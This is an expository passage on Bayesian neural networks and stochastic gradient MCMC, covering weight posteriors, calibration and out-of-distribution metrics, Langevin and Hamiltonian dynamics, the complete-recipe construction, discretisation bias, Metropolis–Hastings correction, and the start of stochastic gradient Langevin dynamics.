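# Stochastic gradient MCMC for Bayesian neural networks: sampling posteriors over weights and over functions

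## Bayesian neural networks and calibrated uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. It averages its predictions over that distribution and should be less confident where the data leave room for doubt. David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out the approach in the 1990s. Nobody can write the distribution down for a network of useful size, so practitioners either substitute a simpler distribution or draw samples. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples by moving randomly through the space of weights so that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Stochastic gradient MCMC does this with small random batches of data, as ordinary training does, and its updates look much like training updates plus noise.

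### From weights to predictions

A neural network computes a function $f(x; w)$ of an input $x$, such as an image, and a vector $w$ of all the network's weights, often millions of them. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. In classification, a final step called the softmax turns the outputs into one probability per class. In regression, the output is a number, and the modeller assumes a distribution, usually a Gaussian, for how measurements scatter around it. In both cases, the weights determine a probability (or a density) $p(y \mid x, w)$ for every possible label $y$.

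For a dataset $D$ of $N$ input-label pairs, the likelihood is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels that actually occurred:

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The weight prior $p(w)$ expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Most work uses independent Gaussians centred on zero, $p(w) \propto \exp(-\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty in machine learning, sets $\sigma = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

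$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

Ordinary training has a place in this picture. A training run that minimises the negative log of the likelihood, with the usual penalty on large weights, is searching for a peak of the weight posterior. It keeps that one point and discards the rest. A Bayesian network keeps them all and predicts with the predictive average, also called the Bayesian model average:

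$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Computing the numerator of Bayes' rule for one particular $w$ takes a single pass over the data. The denominator $p(D)$ is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the weights. If the model were linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the exponent of the numerator would be quadratic in $w$ and the posterior would be a Gaussian with a known formula. In a neural network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next and pass through nonlinear functions, so the exponent is not quadratic and the posterior has many separate peaks. Computing the integral on a grid is also infeasible, because ten values per weight would require $10^{100}$ points for a network of a hundred weights.

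The predictive distribution can be computed exactly for some special priors. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) studies regression networks whose inner layers may take only $J$ candidate settings. For each candidate, only the last layer remains unknown, which is a linear problem, so the exact predictive distribution is a mixture of $J$ Gaussians. The finite set of candidates replaces the integral over inner-layer weights with a sum. With the usual continuous prior, the integral for the predictive average has no closed form, as Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) note in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*

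Samples get around both integrals. Since $p(D)$ does not depend on $w$, it vanishes from the gradient of the log posterior:

$$\nabla_w \log p(w \mid D) = \nabla_w \log p(D \mid w) + \nabla_w \log p(w).$$

Both terms on the right are things that standard deep-learning software computes routinely, and they are all that a gradient-based sampler needs in order to have the weight posterior as its long-run distribution. Given $S$ samples $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(S)}$, the predictive average becomes a plain mean:

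$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w^{(s)}).$$

The samples get equal weight in the average because the sampler already draws more of them from more probable regions of weight space. If three samples give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the third lowers the average to 0.70, well below either of the others.

A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across the posterior is at most 0.5, and the error of a mean over $S$ independent samples is typically no more than $0.5/\sqrt{S}$. For 100 samples this is 0.05, regardless of the number of weights. Successive MCMC samples are correlated, however, so a chain needs more of them, sometimes far more, and a chain that never leaves one region can be badly wrong at any length. Prediction also requires storing and running a whole network for each sample. According to Sommer and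 Rügamer (2026) in *Position*, which argues that sampling is the future of the field, prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when the work is spread over ten processor cores.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the function

Two inputs can have the same predictive average of 0.5 for different reasons. Every posterior sample may give 0.5, in which case the samples agree that the outcome is a coin toss. The average is also 0.5 when half the samples give a probability near 1 and half give a probability near 0. Each sample then makes a confident prediction, but the data are not enough to determine which is right.

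Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls these data uncertainty and model uncertainty; the literature also uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Measuring a table with a ruler illustrates data uncertainty: each reading differs a little, and taking more readings does not make any single one less noisy. Model uncertainty is what a classifier has after training on a hundred dogs and one cat, and more cat pictures reduce it. For regression the two add up exactly. If the network with weights $w$ predicts a mean $f(x; w)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x; w)$, then

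$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\!\left[\sigma^2(x; w)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{w}\!\left[f(x; w)\right],$$

where $w$ follows the weight posterior. If half the samples predict 2 and half predict 4, each with noise variance 1, the total variance is 1 + 1 = 2. A single trained network has only the noise term. The spread between samples is what the Bayesian treatment adds, and it should grow for inputs far from the training data. It is still uncertainty within a chosen model, though. If no setting of the weights fits the true function, or if the assumed noise is of the wrong kind, the posterior can narrow confidently around a wrong answer.

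### Measuring whether the confidence is right

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For a classifier that outputs a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

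A calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence gets about 80 of them right. If only 65 are right, the classifier is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 4 either way, so it is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 15 but could easily explain one of 3.

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns such gaps into one number. The recipe is to sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

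$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose the same classifier also made 300 predictions at 95% confidence and got 282 of them, or 94%, right. Its ECE is $\tfrac{100}{400} \times 15 + \tfrac{300}{400} \times 1 = 4.5$ points, a modest average that hides the 15-point gap in the group of 100. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and because it adds absolute values, chance gaps in bins with few predictions accumulate instead of cancelling. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) therefore describe binned estimates as biased in *Rethinking Early Stopping*.

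A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of an event that has probability 0.9 in one half of the population and 0.1 in the other, and a forecaster who always predicts 0.5. The event occurs half the time overall, so the calibration error is zero, but the forecasts don't distinguish the two halves.

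Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does penalise such a forecaster. It is the average, over test examples, of the negative log of the probability given to the true label:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Lower negative log-likelihood is better, and only the true probabilities minimize it in expectation. Papers often report it without the minus sign, as test log-likelihood, where higher is better. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.69 on average in natural logarithms, and one who gives the true probabilities scores 0.33.

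The drawback of this sensitivity is that NLL mixes calibration with accuracy. Berta and colleagues write the expected loss as the sum of calibration error, which the best possible relabelling of the confidences would remove, and refinement error, which no relabelling can reduce because it reflects how well the forecasts separate the classes. In the example of 100 predictions at 80%, if there are only two classes and 65 predictions are right, the NLL is 0.71, of which 0.06 is calibration error. A better classifier that gets 95 right but still reports 80% is underconfident by the same 15 points. Its calibration error is larger, at 0.09, but its NLL is only 0.29. A method that improves test log-likelihood may therefore have become more accurate, better calibrated, or both, and a separate calibration measure is needed to tell which.

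Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were markedly overconfident. Berta and colleagues report that models pre-trained with a single pass over a large dataset are now often well calibrated without correction, while training for many passes over the data, as in much fine-tuning, still harms calibration. Temperature scaling, available since 2017, can correct this with little computation. It divides the network's outputs before the softmax by a single number chosen on held-out data, which leaves accuracy unchanged. A fair test of a Bayesian network's calibration therefore compares it with an ordinary network after temperature scaling.

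### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shirt shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. The detector gives each input a score, for example the highest class probability. The usual performance measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

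AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the confidences are badly calibrated. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, although no answer could have been right. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. Halving every score would ruin a good classifier's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. Detection results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar data the experimenter picks. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Valdenegro-Toro lists the related photographs of CIFAR-100 as a near, hard case and handwritten digits as a far, easy one. A good detection score is therefore not evidence of calibration,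 nor does a low ECE on ordinary test images show that the network will flag unfamiliar ones.

### Weights or functions

The metrics so far, from ECE to AUROC, depend on the weights only through the function the network computes, which suggests putting the probability distribution on functions directly. The standard tool for that is the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are jointly Gaussian. A mean function $m(x)$ and a kernel $k(x, x')$ determine it completely. The vector of function values has mean $(m(x_1), \dots, m(x_M))$ and a covariance matrix with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$. For example, the kernel $\exp(-(x - x')^2 / 2\ell^2)$ describes smooth functions that vary over distances of about $\ell$. Function values have a correlation of 0.61 at inputs $\ell$ apart and 0.01 at inputs $3\ell$ apart. A modeler who expects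 a smooth or seasonal trend can choose a kernel to match.

In *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wu, Xuan and Lu (2024) argue for working with functions instead of weights. A network's weights have no individual meaning, so it is hard to turn real knowledge into a prior over them, and functions drawn from a Gaussian weight prior tend to flatten out as networks get deeper. Sommer and Rügamer question how much this matters in practice. They point to recent networks with plain Gaussian weight priors that match or beat the best alternatives, and suggest that such priors may regularise large networks usefully. The two approaches meet in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the functions that a random network computes follow a Gaussian process.

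Redundancy in the weights is another reason to focus on functions. Reordering the 16 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the function, so in general at least $16!$, or about 21 trillion, weight settings give the same function. Visiting more than one of these orderings does not improve a sampler's predictions. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that a sampler should be judged in practice by how well it covers the space of functions. But computers store and update a finite list of weights, while a distribution over functions has infinitely many dimensions. This leaves the question of whether to sample weights or functions.

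## Langevin and Hamiltonian dynamics that leave the posterior unchanged

Whether the samples are weights or functions, a sampler needs a random process whose stationary distribution, the one that the process leaves unchanged, is the target. For the weight posterior the target is proportional to $\exp(-U(w))$, where the potential energy

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

is the negative log of the numerator in Bayes' rule. Low energy means high probability. The Langevin equation, which takes its name from the physicist Paul Langevin, adds noise to gradient descent on $U$, so that the weights never settle:

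$$dw = -\nabla U(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB.$$

The first term is the drift and the second is the diffusion. $B$ is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk with many tiny steps. Over a short time $\epsilon$, the weights move by $-\epsilon \nabla U(w)$ plus $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times a standard normal vector. The square root is there because the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to time. Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* that otherwise two independent steps of length $\epsilon$ would not add up to one of length $2\epsilon$.

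In one Langevin step with a gradient of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the drift moves a weight by 0.0001 and the noise moves it by about 0.014. Over short times, almost all of the movement comes from the noise, and the drift matters only because it keeps pushing in the same direction.

### Why the density does not change

The argument is easier for a large cloud of independent copies of the process than for a single path. The density $p(w, t)$ of the cloud obeys the Fokker–Planck equation,

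$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot F, \qquad F = -p\,\nabla U - \nabla p.$$

$F$ is the probability flux, the direction and rate at which probability flows at a point, and its divergence $\nabla \cdot F$ is the net outflow from a small region. The term $-p\nabla U$ comes from the drift, which moves copies downhill in $U$, and the term $-\nabla p$ comes from the noise. The noise is equally likely to push a copy in any direction, but more copies leave a crowded region than enter it, so the cloud spreads from dense regions to sparse ones.

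Now suppose that the cloud already has the target density, $p = e^{-U}/Z$ with $Z$ the unknown normalising constant. By the chain rule $\nabla p = -p\,\nabla U$, and so

$$F = -p\,\nabla U + p\,\nabla U = 0.$$

The downhill drift and the outward spreading cancel at every point, so the density does not change. The normalizing constant $Z$ drops out, but the factor $\sqrt{2}$ in the noise is essential. Replacing it with $\sqrt{2T}$ changes the flux to $-p\nabla U - T\nabla p$, which vanishes when $p \propto \exp(-U/T)$. This density is a flattened posterior for $T > 1$ and a sharpened one for $T < 1$.

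Leaving the target unchanged is a weaker property than reaching it from elsewhere. For a standard normal target, where $U = w^2/2$, the equation has an exact solution, which Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, uses as a test case:

$$w_t = e^{-t} w_0 + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2t}}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

If the process starts at $w_0 = 3$, its distribution has mean 1.10 and variance 0.86 at $t = 1$, and mean 0.15 and variance 0.998 at $t = 3$. If noise acts in every direction and $U$ satisfies mild conditions, the target is the only stationary distribution, and the process converges to it from any starting point.

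Convergence to the posterior can be extremely slow, however. The energy $U = 20(w^4 - 2w^2)$ has two equal valleys at $w = \pm 1$ with a barrier of height 20 between them. A process that starts in one valley explores it in well under one time unit, but typically takes tens of millions of time units to cross to the other. The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, so even a process with vanishing flux at the posterior may not sample all of them in a practical running time.

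### Momentum, friction and noise

A random walk covers a distance that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Giving the weights momentum makes them travel in a consistent direction for longer. The picture from mechanics is a puck that slides without friction over a landscape of height $U$. Its state is a pair $(w, r)$ of position and momentum, its mass is a matrix $M$ (often the identity), and its total energy, the Hamiltonian, is

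$$H(w, r) = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2} r^\top M^{-1} r.$$

Hamilton's equations of motion are

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = M^{-1} r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -\nabla U(w).$$

The total energy stays constant along any path, because the two contributions to its rate of change cancel:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \nabla U^\top M^{-1} r - r^\top M^{-1} \nabla U = 0.$$

The flow also preserves volume, because the velocity of $w$ does not depend on $w$ and the velocity of $r$ does not depend on $r$. Probability density therefore stays constant along each path of constant energy, so a distribution whose density depends only on energy, such as $\exp(-H)$, does not change. Since $\exp(-H)$ is the product of $\exp(-U(w))$ and a Gaussian in $r$, discarding the momentum $r$ leaves samples of $w$ from the posterior.

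Without randomness, though, each copy keeps the energy it started with. For the standard normal target with $M = 1$, the pair $(w, r)$ moves around a circle, so a puck released at rest from $w = 1$ stays between $-1$ and $1$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) solves this by drawing a fresh momentum from $\mathcal{N}(0, M)$ at the start of every trajectory. Here, a trajectory of duration $T$ takes $w$ to $w \cos T + r \sin T$. Chok shows how much the new position's dependence on the old one varies with $T$. At $T = \pi/2$ the new position equals the fresh momentum and is an independent sample. At $T = \pi/8$ it still contains 92% of the old position. At $T = \pi$ it is $-w$ whatever the momentum, so the chain alternates between two points forever, although every step leaves the target unchanged.

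The alternative is to refresh the momentum continuously, by a little friction and a little noise:

$$dw = M^{-1} r\,dt, \qquad dr = -\nabla U(w)\,dt - C M^{-1} r\,dt + \sqrt{2C}\,dB.$$

Physicists call this underdamped Langevin dynamics, and they call the equation without momentum overdamped Langevin dynamics. The friction and noise terms alone form a Langevin equation for $r$ whose potential is the kinetic energy, so by the flux argument they leave the Gaussian over momentum unchanged. The remaining terms are Hamilton's equations, which leave $\exp(-H)$ unchanged. The full dynamics, which combine both sets of terms, also leave $\exp(-H)$ unchanged.

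The same matrix $C$ has to appear in both the friction and the noise. If both are scalars, with friction $C$ and noise $\sqrt{2B}$, the stationary density is $\exp(-(C/B)H)$. Twice the proper noise variance, $B = 2C$, gives weights from $\exp(-U/2)$, a posterior that is too wide. Minibatches can cause this error because they add noise of their own. The size of $C$ can be chosen freely. Small values give long, smooth trajectories like those of HMC. In the limit of large friction, after a rescaling of time, the position follows the overdamped equation again.

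### The general recipe

Each of these arguments is specific to its process, and every new sampler would need another. Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, replaced them with a single construction. Let $z$ be the full state, either $w$ alone or $w$ with auxiliary variables such as the momentum, and let $H(z)$ be the target energy, so that the target density is proportional to $\exp(-H(z))$. Choose a positive semidefinite matrix $D(z)$ (not the dataset, which shares the letter) and a skew-symmetric matrix $Q(z)$. Positive semidefinite means that $v^\top D v \geq 0$ for every vector $v$, and skew-symmetric that $Q_{ij} = -Q_{ji}$. Then run

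$$dz = b(z)\,dt + \sqrt{2D(z)}\,dB, \qquad b(z) = -\left[D(z) + Q(z)\right]\nabla H(z) + \Gamma(z),$$

$$\Gamma_i(z) = \sum_j \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\left(D_{ij}(z) + Q_{ij}(z)\right).$$

$D$ determines the strength of the noise and the downhill drift that balances it. $Q$ adds motion without noise. Since $v^\top Q v = 0$ for any $v$, the drift $-Q\nabla H$ is perpendicular to the gradient and follows contours of equal energy.

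The proof extends the flux calculation. For a general process the flux is $F_i = b_i p - \sum_j \partial_j (D_{ij}\,p)$. When $p \propto e^{-H}$, the identity $p\,\nabla H = -\nabla p$ turns the drift part into a derivative of a product:

$$b_i\,p = \sum_j (D_{ij} + Q_{ij})\,\partial_j p + p \sum_j \partial_j (D_{ij} + Q_{ij}) = \sum_j \partial_j\left[(D_{ij} + Q_{ij})\,p\right].$$

The terms in $D$ cancel against the diffusion, leaving the flux $F_i = \sum_j \partial_j (Q_{ij}\,p)$. This flux can be nonzero, but its divergence $\sum_{i,j} \partial_i \partial_j (Q_{ij}\,p)$ is zero because the terms for $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ cancel. Probability therefore circulates without changing the density, as it does in Hamiltonian dynamics, which follows the contours of $H$.

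A stationary density therefore does not require the flux itself to vanish. Barp, Takao and colleagues (2021) show in *A Unifying and Canonical Description of Measure-Preserving Diffusions* that the flux vanishes exactly when the process is reversible, meaning that its paths look statistically the same when run backwards in time. Reversible processes have the drift $-D\nabla H$ plus the derivatives of $D$.

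The dynamics described so far correspond to simple choices of the two matrices:

| Dynamics | State | $D$ | $Q$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | $w$ | $I$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Langevin with position-dependent noise | $w$ | $D(w)$ | $0$ | $\sum_j \partial_j D_{ij}(w)$ |
| Hamiltonian | $(w, r)$ | $0$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -I \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $0$ |
| Hamiltonian with friction and noise | $(w, r)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & C \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -I \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $0$ |

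For the Hamiltonian row, $\nabla H = (\nabla U, M^{-1}r)$, and multiplying it by $-Q$ gives $(M^{-1}r, -\nabla U)$, the right-hand side of Hamilton's equations.

### Noise that depends on position

$\Gamma$ is zero whenever the matrices are constant, but it should not be left out when they vary. There are good reasons to let the noise vary. Chok's example is Neal's funnel, a distribution in which one variable $v$ sets the variance $e^v$ of all the others. The variance is 0.018 at $v = -4$ and 55 at $v = 4$, so a step small enough for the neck of the funnel makes almost no progress in its mouth. Making larger moves in the mouth than in the neck requires a $D$ that depends on position.

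In one dimension $Q$ has to be zero and the recipe reduces to

$$dx = \left(-D(x)\,U'(x) + D'(x)\right)dt + \sqrt{2D(x)}\,dB.$$

The flux is $(-DU' + D')\,p - (Dp)'$. The two terms with $D'$ cancel, leaving $-D\,(U'p + p')$, which is zero at $p = e^{-U}$. Without the correction $D'$ in the drift, the flux at $e^{-U}$ would be $-D'p$, so probability would flow towards regions of low noise. The process would then settle on the density $p \propto e^{-U}/D$ instead.

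A flat target on the interval from 0 to 1, with reflecting walls, shows the size of the error. Let $D(x) = 1 + x$, so that the noise is stronger on the right. Since $U' = 0$, the drift $-DU'$ is zero, and a process with only this drift spends 58% of its time in the left half because it leaves the noisier right half more quickly. Adding the correction $D' = 1$, a constant push to the right, restores an even split between the halves. This holds under the Itô convention, in which the position at the start of each small step sets the size of the noise, as in an ordinary computer simulation.

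The sign of $\Gamma$ also matters. It is correct in Ma and colleagues' theorem, but their discrete update subtracts a bracket containing $\Gamma$, which reverses the sign, and Fearnhead and colleagues' general update has the same error. In the flat example, the wrong sign gives a density proportional to $1/D^2$, so the sampler spends 67% of its time in the left half, which is worse than with no correction. Ma and colleagues' algorithm for their own new sampler has the correct sign.

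That sampler combines momentum with friction and a $Q$ that varies with position, so its correction comes from the derivatives of $Q$. Ma and colleagues tested it on two one-dimensional targets, one with a single peak ($U = w^2/2$) and one with two ($U = w^4 - 2w^2$). It recovered both targets with the correction but converged to the wrong distribution on each without it. These are toy problems, but because they are one-dimensional, the true density is available for comparison.

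Mistakes of this kind also occur in careful work. Ma and colleagues recount that earlier papers on Langevin samplers with position-dependent noise used a different $\Gamma$, and that later work traced the discrepancy to a density measured against a different definition of volume. A density is probability per unit of volume, so a sampler can be correct for one definition of volume and wrong for another.

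### What "complete" means

Any valid $D$ and $Q$ in the recipe leave the target unchanged. Ma and colleagues also prove a converse, which is why their title calls the recipe "complete". Take any continuous Markov process, meaning one that makes no jumps and whose next move depends only on its present state. Suppose that it has a unique stationary density $p^s$ and that the flux at that density, $b_i p^s - \sum_j \partial_j(D_{ij}\,p^s)$, is integrable. Then some skew-symmetric $Q$ puts the drift in the form of the recipe. The proof uses the fact that the flux of a stationary process has zero divergence. A Fourier transform turns the search for $Q$ into a set of linear equations, which they solve explicitly.

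Barp and colleagues show that the integrability condition comes from the Fourier method and is unnecessary in Euclidean space. On curved spaces or spaces with holes, the recipe needs an additional term. For example, a point moving round a circle at constant speed leaves the uniform distribution on the circle unchanged, but the recipe does not allow this motion because $Q$ is zero in one dimension. Network weights are in Euclidean space, so they do not need the additional term.

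Because the recipe is complete, it can test whether a proposed sampler is correct. If no skew-symmetric $Q$ reproduces the sampler's drift for the intended target, the sampler has some other stationary distribution. The same check applies to a sampler lifted to function space. All pairs $D$, $Q$ are equally correct, but they can differ enormously in how fast they mix, and the recipe doesn't help choose a fast one. The theorem doesn't fully cover HMC, because redrawing the momentum is a jump, but the redraw still leaves the Gaussian over momentum unchanged.

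### Finite steps

A computer cannot follow these equations exactly except in special cases, so it takes steps of finite length. The simplest scheme, the Euler step, holds the drift fixed for a time $\epsilon$:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \epsilon\,\nabla U(w_k) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The literature calls this the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. For any fixed $\epsilon$ its stationary distribution is not quite the target. For the standard normal target $\nabla U(w) = w$, and the update is $w_{k+1} = (1 - \epsilon)\,w_k + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi_k$. The noise is independent of $w_k$, so the variances add, and a stationary variance $v$ must satisfy

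$$v = (1 - \epsilon)^2 v + 2\epsilon, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad v = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon - \epsilon^2} = \frac{1}{1 - \epsilon/2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the variance is 1.053 instead of 1, and running the chain longer does not reduce it. At $\epsilon = 1$ the update no longer depends on the old position, so the chain produces independent samples, but from a distribution with twice the correct variance. For $\epsilon \geq 2$ the chain has no stationary distribution, and above 2 the weights oscillate with growing amplitude.

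Smaller steps reduce this bias but make successive samples more correlated. Their correlation is $1 - \epsilon$, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ about 19 steps are equivalent to one independent sample for estimating the mean. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the variance improves to 1.005, but 199 steps are needed to match one independent sample.

With many weights, the direction with the smallest variance limits the step size. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) treats a Gaussian target with any covariance matrix, and its recursion implies that the variance in each principal direction is inflated by its own factor. According to *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019), a direction with variance $1/\alpha$ is sampled with variance $1/(\alpha(1 - \epsilon\alpha/2))$, and the chain is stable only for $\epsilon < 2/\alpha$. If one direction has variance 1 and another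 0.0001, keeping the variance error in the narrow direction to 5% requires $\epsilon = 0.00001$, and the wide direction then needs about 200,000 steps per independent sample. The usual remedy is a constant $D$ close to the covariance of the target, which puts all directions on the same scale. The full matrix is impractical for a network with millions of weights, so only cruder versions, such as a diagonal $D$, can be used.

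Dimension also affects how much the bias matters. In a million dimensions, the squared length of a standard normal vector is 1,000,000, give or take 1,400. Vectors from the Euler chain at $\epsilon = 0.1$ have a squared length of about 1,053,000, so one sample is enough to tell the two distributions apart, even though the variance of each coordinate is off by only 5%. *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) suggests that the step may not have to shrink much as the dimension grows if the quantities of interest depend on only a few coordinates at a time. But a network's prediction depends on all its weights, so this result does not automatically apply to the predictive average.

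Better numerical schemes reduce the error with almost no extra computation. The Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme replaces the noise $\xi_k$ with the average of the current and previous noise vectors. For the standard normal target, its stationary variance is exactly 1 for every stable step size. Chok also finds that it has much less bias than Euler steps on a 25-dimensional Gaussian.

For Hamiltonian dynamics the choice of scheme is critical. Plain Euler steps multiply $w^2 + r^2$ by $1 + \epsilon^2$ every time, so 1,000 steps at $\epsilon = 0.1$ increase the energy about 21,000-fold. The leapfrog scheme avoids this with half a step of momentum, a full step of position and another half step of momentum:

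$$r_{k+1/2} = r_k - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w_k), \quad w_{k+1} = w_k + \epsilon M^{-1} r_{k+1/2}, \quad r_{k+1} = r_{k+1/2} - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w_{k+1}).$$

The leapfrog integrator preserves volume exactly and retraces its path when the momentum changes sign. On the standard normal, its energy error stays bounded and its samples have variance $1/(1 - \epsilon^2/4)$, or 1.0025 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. An Euler step of size $\epsilon$ for the Langevin equation is a single leapfrog step of length $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ with fresh momentum.

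### The Metropolis–Hastings correction

The Metropolis–Hastings correction removes the bias of finite steps altogether. It treats the numerical step as a proposal $w'$, which the chain accepts with probability

$$a(w, w') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(w')\,q(w \mid w')}{\pi(w)\,q(w' \mid w)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the target density and $q(w' \mid w)$ is the density with which the scheme proposes $w'$ from $w$. When the chain rejects a proposal, it stays at $w$ and counts that position again. The normalising constant of $\pi$ cancels in the ratio.

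In the long run, accepted moves from $w$ to $w'$ occur at rate $\pi(w)\,q(w' \mid w)\,a(w, w')$, which equals the smaller of $\pi(w)\,q(w' \mid w)$ and $\pi(w')\,q(w \mid w')$. Swapping $w$ and $w'$ leaves this expression the same, so moves in the two directions balance for every pair of points and $\pi$ stays unchanged. This holds for any proposal, so Chok leaves $\Gamma$ out of a corrected sampler with position-dependent noise, where it adds computation and brings little benefit. Leaving $\Gamma$ out of an uncorrected sampler changes the distribution it samples.

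For the standard normal and an Euler proposal, the formula simplifies to $\min(1, \exp(-\epsilon(w'^2 - w^2)/4))$. The chain accepts every move towards the centre and rejects a few of the moves outwards. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it accepts a move from 0 to 0.5 with probability 0.994 and one from 1 to 2 with probability 0.93. These rare rejections reduce the variance from 1.053 to 1. For leapfrog trajectories the two proposal terms cancel, and the acceptance probability is $\min(1, \exp(H(w, r) - H(w', r')))$, which depends only on the numerical energy error.

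Errors accumulate over dimensions, so the step has to shrink to keep the acceptance rate reasonable. According to Fearnhead and colleagues, a corrected Langevin sampler needs a number of steps proportional to $d^{1/3}$ to explore a target with $d$ independent coordinates, and works best when it accepts about 57% of proposals. A random walk that ignores the gradient needs a number proportional to $d$. Going from one weight to a million therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100 for the Langevin sampler and by a million for the random walk.

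That would be tolerable for neural networks if each decision took little compute, but each one needs the change in $U$, a sum over the whole dataset. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes as many network evaluations as 500 batches of 100 images, and a rejection wastes them. With minibatch gradients, the probability of the reverse move is also often infeasible to compute, as Ma and colleagues note. Chok names Bayesian neural networks as a main case for dropping the correction, and recommends the underdamped equation with minibatch gradients for large models and datasets. Without rejections, the step size has to be small enough to limit the bias, and Chok advises repeating the run at several small step sizes to see whether the conclusions change.

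## Sampling with minibatch gradients

Even without the Metropolis–Hastings correction, every Langevin or leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, 200 passes over the data allow 200 such steps, while ordinary training with batches of 100 images makes 100,000 updates. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, reduced the computation per sampling step by replacing the full gradient in the Langevin update with a gradient from a small random batch.

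### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

At step $k$, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws a random batch $B_k$ of $n$ examples and sets

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \epsilon\left(\nabla \log p(w_k) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_k)\right) + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;\xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Welling and Teh define $\epsilon$ as twice this value, which matters only when comparing step sizes. The gradient of the log prior moves the weights towards values that are plausible under the prior, the sum over the batch moves them towards a better fit to the data, and $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi_k$ is the noise of the Langevin equation.

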